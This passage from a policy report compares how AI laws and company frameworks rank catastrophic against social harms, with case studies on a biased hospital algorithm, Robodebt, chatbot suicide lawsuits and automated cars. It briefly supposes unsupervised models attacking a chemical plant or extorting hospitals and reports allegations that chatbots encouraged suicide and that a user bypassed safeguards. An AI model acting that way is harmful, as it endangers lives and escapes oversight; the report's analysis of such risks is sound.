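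They may even miss the kind of attack that their supporters often have in mind. If the intruder in Monterrey had reached the pumps and poisoned several hundred people, SB 53's provision on cyberattacks would probably not have applied, because a person was directing Claude, unless Claude had worked unsupervised for long stretches. The FRONTIER Act's wording on cyber weapons fits better, but it requires assistance that is not publicly available, and it is unclear whether adding speed and background knowledge to public methods would count. The definitions set what a developer must plan for and report, so a cautious company could still plan for such an attack, but the law would not clearly require it to.

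### What the federal bill would do with the definition

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, counting the probability and size of both. This test does not give physical safety absolute priority, because a sufficiently useful model could pass with some risk of mass death. The test does not consider discrimination separately, although an assessor might subtract it from the benefits.

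The bill's strongest power also depends on the definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. The government therefore could not repeat its improvised use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 if its reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill contains no comparable power to suspend a model for discrimination, however widespread.

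The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act support it partly because of the danger and partly because it keeps regulation narrow. Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation a "four-alarm fire" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Representative Scott Franklin liked that the bill would reach only a handful of companies and leave startups alone. A rule on biased hiring would apply to thousands of employers and software firms, many of which would complain to their representatives about the paperwork. Catastrophic harm is therefore easier to legislate against for a reason unrelated to how serious it is.

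Franklin's colleagues also wanted one national standard, which means federal law would preempt, or override, state law. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same sponsors, would have preempted state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it traded away civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

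The July bill addresses part of Haworth's complaint. It would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the targets are the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules about how businesses and other users deploy AI, so a state could still regulate hiring software. State action on discrimination would matter more because Congress would leave that issue to the states while taking over catastrophic risk.

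On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It also covers frontier models and would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The two bills differ mainly on preemption of state law. Jacobs described her proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She listed threats to public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on", but none of the three sponsors mentioned bias.

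Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it would apply only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stricter rules later. The debate in Washington is therefore about how strictly to regulate catastrophic risk and who should do it, and hardly anyone proposes covering discrimination in the same bill.

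Legislators elsewhere have settled on similar tools. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, compared American and foreign rules and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, tests for dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. These tools aren't limited to weapons. A legislature could require a framework for discrimination with the same clauses, and Colorado's did something close to that in 2024.

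### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado's May 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that helped make consequential decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Most companies that used one had to assess its impact every year, tell people when it was helping to make a decision about them, and offer an appeal if the decision was adverse. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

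Governor Jared Polis signed the bill reluctantly. He wrote that discrimination laws usually concern intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. (Disparate-impact law is a long-standing exception to this.) He also feared that complicated state rules would drive developers away, and he asked legislators to improve the law before it took effect.

Businesses complained that "reasonable care" was vague and assessments were expensive. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it passed SB 26-189, which removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination before any company had to comply with it. The replacement relies mainly on telling people that an automated system contributed to a decision and giving them ways to question the result.

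Discrimination remains illegal in Colorado, and people who learn that software contributed to their rejection are better placed to sue. But the original law would have made companies look for bias before anyone complained. Notice is a poor substitute for that testing because a single applicant sees only one rejection and cannot tell whether the software rejects one group more often.

Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits AI discrimination only when someone develops or deploys a system with the intent to discriminate, and under that law disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The Texas rule will therefore cover very little algorithmic bias.

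### The claim that bias rules impose ideology

The Trump administration objects to such rules on principle as well as for their cost. In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, the president singled out Colorado, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also objected to a patchwork of state rules in general, but he made no similar complaint about laws on catastrophic risk.

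An earlier order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), gave the example of an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, because its developer had tuned it to produce diverse images. In February 2024, after users published such images from Gemini, Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people. The administration therefore has at least one good example of a company making a model less accurate while trying to make it more inclusive.

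Whether a bias rule does the same depends on why a system's results differ between groups. Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, and the employer wants to meet the four-fifths rule of thumb, which would require passing 40 women. If the scores predict performance equally well for both sexes, the employer can meet it only by passing five women whom the tool ranks lower than men it rejects, and the administration's description fits. Suppose instead that the tool marks people down for career breaks, which are unrelated to job performance. Removing that penalty would pass more women and predict performance better.

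The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs is a real example of this, because correcting the racial gap made it better at the task the hospitals cared about. Critics of the orders can therefore answer that rules against bias often require systems to be more accurate. They also say that government officials should not decide which outputs are true, an objection that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made to the administration's plans in 2025.

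Colorado's definition covered only unlawful differences in treatment or impact, so it relied on existing discrimination law and did not require equal results. The administration's objection is stronger for one of the exceptions, under which a company's use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination did not count as discrimination. A White applicant who lost out because of such a program would reasonably have felt that the law protected other people more than him.

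That is an argument for removing the exception and keeping the tests. Several recent audits of hiring models found gaps that favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Proving that AI companies have trained a progressive bias into their models takes the same kind of audit as proving the opposite. The administration in effect accepts this for its own purchases, since its 2025 order requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It has given ideological bias a higher priority while lowering the priority of another kind of social harm.

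### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act began as a law about rights and product safety, and its strictest rules still concern social harm more than physical harm. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, including scoring people on their social behaviour and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It has no comparable list of bans on particular physical dangers, although it prohibits some manipulation that causes significant harm, which can include physical harm.

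The larger body of rules applies to "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to begin in August 2026 for hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and similar uses. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards companies needed to understand how to comply were not ready, and that some countries had not yet appointed their regulators. More than a hundred civil society groups attacked the Omnibus package, which also included proposals to loosen data protection, as a historic rollback of digital rights. They had reason to worry that another faulty benefits model could lead to false accusations against families during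 the delay.

But the delay affects rules on physical harm as well as social harm, so it should not be read as a choice of one over the other. The first group of postponed duties also covers AI that controls safety in water, gas, electricity and road traffic, and companies selling it have gained as much time as those selling software to personnel departments. The second group covers medical devices, lifts and machinery.

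The duties aimed at catastrophic risk still take effect first. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. Providers of the most capable of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the details depend on a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025.

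### Where fundamental rights went in the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, governments and campaigners. A company may follow it or show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour

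Three of these overlap with SB 53's definition, but no American frontier law mentions manipulation, which is a social harm. The code's concern about manipulation includes the distortion of democratic processes, even if no one dies.

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in the compulsory list of systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a second list of risks that companies might consider. The final code requires companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, and to consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society when they do. But the company makes the first judgement about whether a risk of discrimination is systemic. If it decides that the risk is not systemic, the code's detailed duties on testing and mitigation do not apply to that risk.

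The Act offers a reason for the move because it requires systemic risks to be specific to the most capable models. A weak model is unlikely to help anyone build a pathogen, but even a simple formula can discriminate, as the Dutch benefits office showed. On this reading, bias belongs under the high-risk rules, which govern how employers and agencies use a model.

Digital rights campaigners objected while the drafts were circulating that optional risks would go unassessed. Their argument has since become stronger, because the high-risk rules, which supposedly cover discrimination, will not apply until December 2027. The Act's definition also refers to a model's reach. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on the same model, one bias could affect applicants to all of them at once, which did not happen when each manager had different prejudices. For that reason, it would have been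 reasonable to keep large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list.

### Britain renames its institute

Governments also rank harms when they tell their own scientists what to test. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park on the most capable models. The government said the institute would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

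In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said a government's main job was to keep its citizens safe. He presented the change as a way to protect people from those who would use AI against democratic institutions, and as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

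Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias. He pointed out that ministers had earlier promised to address a wide range of harms through this institute, and said it was unclear whether they still had a plan to address those harms elsewhere. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can both act against discriminatory software, but neither has the institute's access to unreleased models.

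The institute's daily work probably changed less than its remit. Kyle said that the work "won't change", and its best-known tests had concerned weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour from the start. It also kept working on some social harms. Its researchers helped run a study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, in which almost 77,000 people talked to 19 language models. Fraud and child abuse images, which the new remit covers, are not mainly physical harms in the sense of death or injury from an attack. The remit now centres on crime and national security and leaves out matters on which voters disagree about what is fair, including bias.

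### The parallel change in the United States

The American institute had a similar history, but with a sharper political argument. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was meant to test advanced models and write technical guidance on topics such as labelling AI-generated content and reducing harmful algorithmic discrimination.

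In March 2025 Wired reported that the standards agency had sent new instructions to the institute's outside research partners. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted, and had asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and told the center to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

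"Demonstrable" is an odd word for that list, because the evidence that software has discriminated is at least as good as the evidence that AI has helped anyone make a chemical weapon. A better reason for a government laboratory to take on the listed risks is that the work requires secret knowledge.

The center still measures what models tell people. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This is a reasonable test of political bias in a model's answers, and it shows that a government institute can measure bias when political leaders want it to.

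### What makes a company stop

The new laws largely build on the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish. These frameworks can change how a company releases a model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model with stricter security and filters against requests for help with such weapons.

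OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has unusually explicit criteria for which risks it tracks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these criteria. Persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked, did not, and OpenAI said it would address that risk through its usage rules and other policies.

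Each requirement is sensible for deciding when to halt a release, but together they exclude almost any harm that consists of many small wrongs. Biased hiring, for example, is plausible and measurable, but it isn't new or instantaneous, and a court can remedy some of it. Google DeepMind drew the boundary differently in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework, alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and loss of control.

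NVIDIA and Cohere, the exceptions Silva noted, also include discrimination. NVIDIA lists it next to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation, so its staff have to consider it in the same risk assessment. Cohere sells AI mainly to businesses, which will ask about this risk because, for example, a bank that used its model to turn down loans unfairly could be sued. Neither company develops the very strongest models, for which the weapons thresholds matter most.

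The other companies do test for bias. Anthropic and OpenAI have published results in the reports that accompany new models. A bad result may lead engineers to retrain the model, but most frameworks do not require retraining before release.

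## Whether physical and social harms can be separated

Officials can classify a harm by how it begins or how it ends. Under either method, an attack that poisons a city's water is a physical harm and a biased loan refusal is usually a social one. But some harms begin as social and end as physical. Discriminatory hospital software may leave a patient untreated, and a welfare office may drive someone to suicide by demanding money they do not owe. Under Galtung's idea of structural violence, such deaths are as serious as deaths in an attack, but a court or regulator still needs evidence that the system caused them.

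### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs helped choose people for programmes that offer very sick patients extra support, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied it using a large hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. It worked in three steps:

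1. The software read each patient's insurance claims for the past year, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the coming year and turned the prediction into a risk score.
3. It automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the programme. It referred others in the top 45 percent to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

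The fault was using cost in the second step. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

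The researchers estimated in a simulation that a fair system would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. A practical repair would probably achieve less. When they trained new versions of the software, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent in the version that predicted cost and 26.7 percent in the version that predicted chronic illness. The doctors' judgement made little difference. Black patients were 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if hospitals had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

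The software gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick White patients. The manufacturer confirmed this by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers and found that having the software predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

Nobody has established how many patients died as a result. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that the gap in diabetes severity between Black and White patients with the same score corresponds to a 30 percent difference in mortality. That figure reflects how ill the patients already were. To estimate the number of deaths, researchers would also need to know how many lives the programme saves.

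In an example with invented numbers, the software gives 1,000 places in the programme to less sick White patients instead of sicker Black patients. The programme saves six of the White patients but would have saved ten of the Black patients. Because of the bias, ten Black patients die who would have lived, and total deaths rise by four. There are two correct ways to count this harm, and neither can replace the other. Someone who measures physical harm by total deaths would record four additional deaths, while someone investigating discrimination would record 1,000 Black patients wrongly passed over, ten of whom died.

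### Is medical AI still biased?

The Obermeyer study's finding is now historical and concerns one product, whose maker began working on a fix before the study was published. More recent studies have found bias in other kinds of medical AI, though not always in the same direction.

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, varied only the patients' demographic details, such as race, income or housing, and collected about 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments several times as often as doctors thought necessary. Some of this bias is toward too much treatment, which can also injure people.

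Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with an AI model that reads chest X-rays. The model was more likely to miss disease in patients from marginalised groups, especially in some combinations of groups, such as Black women. A missed diagnosis leads to physical harm more directly than a low place on a list for extra nursing. But both studies measured what the models recommended or detected, and did not follow patients to see who became sicker. The models they tested are also now old by the standards of the field. The studies justify testing current medical AI for bias, but they do not provide a number of deaths to compare with the risk of an attack.

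### Robodebt and the deaths that followed

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, it compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their tax records to find overpayments.

The tax records often showed only a year's total income, while benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The system therefore spread the total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. The system would record her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she was on benefits. It would then bill her for money she had been entitled to, unless she could produce old payslips to prove it wrong.

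A court ruled Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the scheme affected more than half a million people and that the government had to refund over A$700 million. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted by the Australian Computer Society). In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

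The evidence about deaths is less complete. The BBC reported that the commission found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two mothers had testified about their sons, Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. The commission described the third death more cautiously, saying it "appears to have resulted" from a letter about a discrepancy in income. Evidence about particular people is a reasonable basis for these findings, but it cannot establish the total number of deaths.

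The claim circulating online that Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme killed more than 2,000 people comes from government data showing that 2,030 people died after receiving one of its letters between July 2016 and October 2018. McCutchan's RMIT University fact check, *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, rated the claim false. The welfare agency had sent 925,000 letters and had not recorded causes of death. Roughly two in every thousand Australians of working age die each year, so a group of that size would have about 1,800 deaths a year without any debt scheme.

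Jane Pirkis, who directs a centre for mental health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides in the period. She had no doubt that Robodebt had led to some of them, but thought it unlikely to have caused a third. The commission doubted that anyone could reliably count the suicides it caused. The true number is therefore at least a few and almost certainly far below 2,030. Better arithmetic will not narrow that range much, because nobody collected the necessary information at the time.

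Officials could have learned more while the robodebt scheme was running. According to Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, the minister Alan Tudge knew of two possibly related deaths but did not review the scheme. The commission concluded that individual deaths may have led the departments to review individual cases, but never led them to review the whole system. If the same people had died together in an office fire, their deaths would have been investigated immediately.

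The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It also said people should have a clear way to challenge such decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules behind them. These are typical remedies for social harm, but they would probably have prevented at least some of the deaths linked to the scheme if Australia had adopted them in 2015.

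### What is known about chatbots and suicide

Lawsuits over suicides raise a harder question about causation, because a chatbot can only influence what a person thinks and does and cannot stop their income or treatment.

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Both sides' claims about the conversations could be true. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether he would have lived if he had not used it.

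By December 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chatbot had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

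The families have yet to prove these claims, and much depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. If it does, they can argue that its design was defective, for example because it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and they may not have to show that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, so those stricter rules would not apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. The settlements compensated the families, but the courts did not decide what had caused the deaths.

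Other claims are even harder to classify as physical or social harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, filed two more suits in October over damage to users' mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If so, causation may be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, because medical experts can compare the schedule with safe practice and with when she died.

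On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also announced separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of illegal practices, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for its predecessor. These figures show that very many people in danger talk to ChatGPT and that OpenAI can change how it answers them, but not whether the conversations make people more or less likely to die.

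About 9 in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered their risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Lawsuits can't show which of these is happening, because nobody sues over a death that was prevented.

There is a little evidence that chatbots can help users. When Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3 percent said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Those students had chosen to use Replika and judged its effect themselves, so this is weak evidence. A four-week trial in 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with nearly 1,000 participants, found that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, but lonely people may use it more. A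 chatbot could also save some users and endanger others, and a small average benefit would not excuse a company that ignored an avoidable danger to teenagers.

### Sixty deaths in one attack, six thousand in many hospitals

All of these cases involve deaths or possible deaths, but none would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. To count, a case must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident" that happens in one of the ways the laws list. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not define "incident" on its own. The table applies the rule to four invented cases in which a frontier model contributes to the deaths.

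| Invented case | Deaths | A single incident? | A listed route? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model without human oversight attacks a chemical plant | 60 in a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model without human oversight extorts money from 3,000 hospitals, one after another, and locks their computers | 6,000 in a year | Probably not | Yes | Doubtful |
| A model gives poor treatment advice in 3,000 hospitals | 6,000 in a year | No | No | No |
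| A chatbot contributes to suicides in many countries | 100 in a year | No | No | No |

Whether the law covers the second case depends largely on the word "single". Extortion by an unsupervised model is a listed route, and the campaign kills 100 times as many people as the attack on the plant. But only two people die at each hospital, so the deaths count only if a court or regulator treats the whole campaign as one incident. The campaign might also qualify by doing more than $1 billion of damage, but those losses would have to come from a single incident too. Bad treatment advice is not a listed route and its harms do not come from a single incident, so removing the word "single" would not bring it under the law.

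The threshold does not apply to everything in SB 53. A developer must also report certain "critical safety incidents", and one death or injury is enough if it results from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. But a chatbot that gives dangerous advice while running normally on its developer's servers would not usually involve either theft or loss of control.

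### Why limit the rule to a single incident?

One reason is that a single event is easier to attribute to a model. It has a time and a place, and investigators can look for the model's part in it. By contrast, an American hospital records more than 100 deaths in an average year, so its staff would be unlikely to notice two more. Even if they did, they would have to separate the model's effect from the effects of new staff, a bad winter or sicker patients.

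SB 53 also treats catastrophe as an emergency. Developers send their reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law's opening findings describe the reports as a way to help the government respond to public safety threats. Emergency officials can evacuate a neighbourhood or disconnect a network, but they can do very little about a treatment error that has been killing a few people a week for a year. Dealing with that kind of error is a job for doctors and medical regulators.

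Another purpose is to keep the duty narrow. The findings refer to warning the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can test before release whether its model gives expert help with a weapon, but it cannot know how 3,000 hospitals will use the model, what records they will give it or whether their doctors will check its advice. The hospitals are better placed to monitor that. I find no better reason for the wording than this, because it assigns each duty to whoever can carry it out.

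### What the rule leaves out

The rule's weakness is that it never counts deaths that occur one or two at a time, however many there are. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, but hardly any crash kills more than 50. A transport department that counted only crashes of that size would report almost no road deaths and might conclude that seat belts weren't worth the money.

Scattered deaths are hard to attribute, but medicine has dealt with this problem before. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those taking a placebo. Doctors usually could not tell which patient's heart attack the drug had caused, but the comparison showed that the drug was causing heart attacks. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise used the software's scores and the patients' records to find a bias that no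 single patient could have detected. Someone has to collect such data, and a law that ignores scattered deaths gives developers no reason to do it.

Silva's objection that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it also applies to the single-incident rule. The rule will tend to miss harm from unequal treatment, because that harm usually accumulates over many separate decisions. This is true even though the rule's wording is neutral and would also exclude scattered deaths among rich White patients.

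California may not revisit the question soon. The law's text in AGORA requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It does not require this for the definition of catastrophic risk.

Deleting "single incident" and adding up deaths over a year would create a different problem, because neither a developer nor the state could tell whether a popular chatbot had contributed to 50 of the tens of thousands of suicides among its users each year. It would be better to add a separate duty to measure harm, which would apply whether or not anyone called the deaths a catastrophe. Developers could give independent researchers protected access to data on dangerous conversations, and hospitals could compare patients' results before and after adopting a model.

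### Where the line is useful

The distinction between physical and social harm works reasonably well for assigning responsibilities to agencies, and California already divides some of the work between offices. Two weeks after SB 53 became law, the governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 has no threshold of 50 deaths, because it is meant to prevent individual deaths.

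The same distinction fails when a government wants to count the people AI has killed or decide how much to spend on preventing further deaths. An official who classifies Robodebt as a social harm, and then counts only deaths classified as physical harm, will miss the suicides that followed it. An incident database could avoid this by recording separately how each harm began, how it ended and how strong the evidence is for the link between the two. It would then record Robodebt as an unlawful demand for money that ended in financial loss for hundreds of thousands of people and in at least three suicides, with strong evidence for the losses and weaker evidence for the number of deaths.

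## How likely large physical harms from AI are

AI systems have already contributed to deaths on the road and perhaps in war. But nobody has publicly shown that a language model was decisive in a mass killing or wrecked a power station. People who expect harm on that scale have to rely on tests of what models can do, attacks that caused no physical damage, and forecasts.

### Crashes of automated cars

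Since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles that drive themselves or assist the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), which insurers fund, calls this the only national reporting rule for such crashes.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60 percent of these crashes, and it was the one in front in 97 percent of the rear-end crashes. In 21 cases, a car moving forward hit a pedestrian or an animal.

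These numbers do not measure how dangerous the cars are. Wiacek gives no count of deaths or injuries. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, another NHTSA presentation on the same crashes, warns that "no safety claims are being made". A car may also be hit from behind because it braked for no reason. Reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 295 in 2023 to 495 in 2024, but the number of driverless cars on the road was growing too.

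A count of crashes involving driverless cars doesn't show whether they are safer than human drivers, which requires comparing crashes per mile. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result. The study is also too small to compare deaths, because about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so average drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the same distance. If the injury finding holds, though, these cars reduce physical harm.

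Driver assistance has a worse record. NHTSA's *Summary Report Standing General Order ADAS L2* defines it as a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to remain fully engaged. In roughly the first ten months of reporting, companies reported 392 crashes involving these systems, in which six people died. In 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. These deaths are very few compared with the roughly 40,000 on American roads each year.

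### War, and the limits of incident databases

The largest death toll involving AI may come from war. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell how many additional deaths the system caused. The American laws on frontier models do not cover this kind of case.

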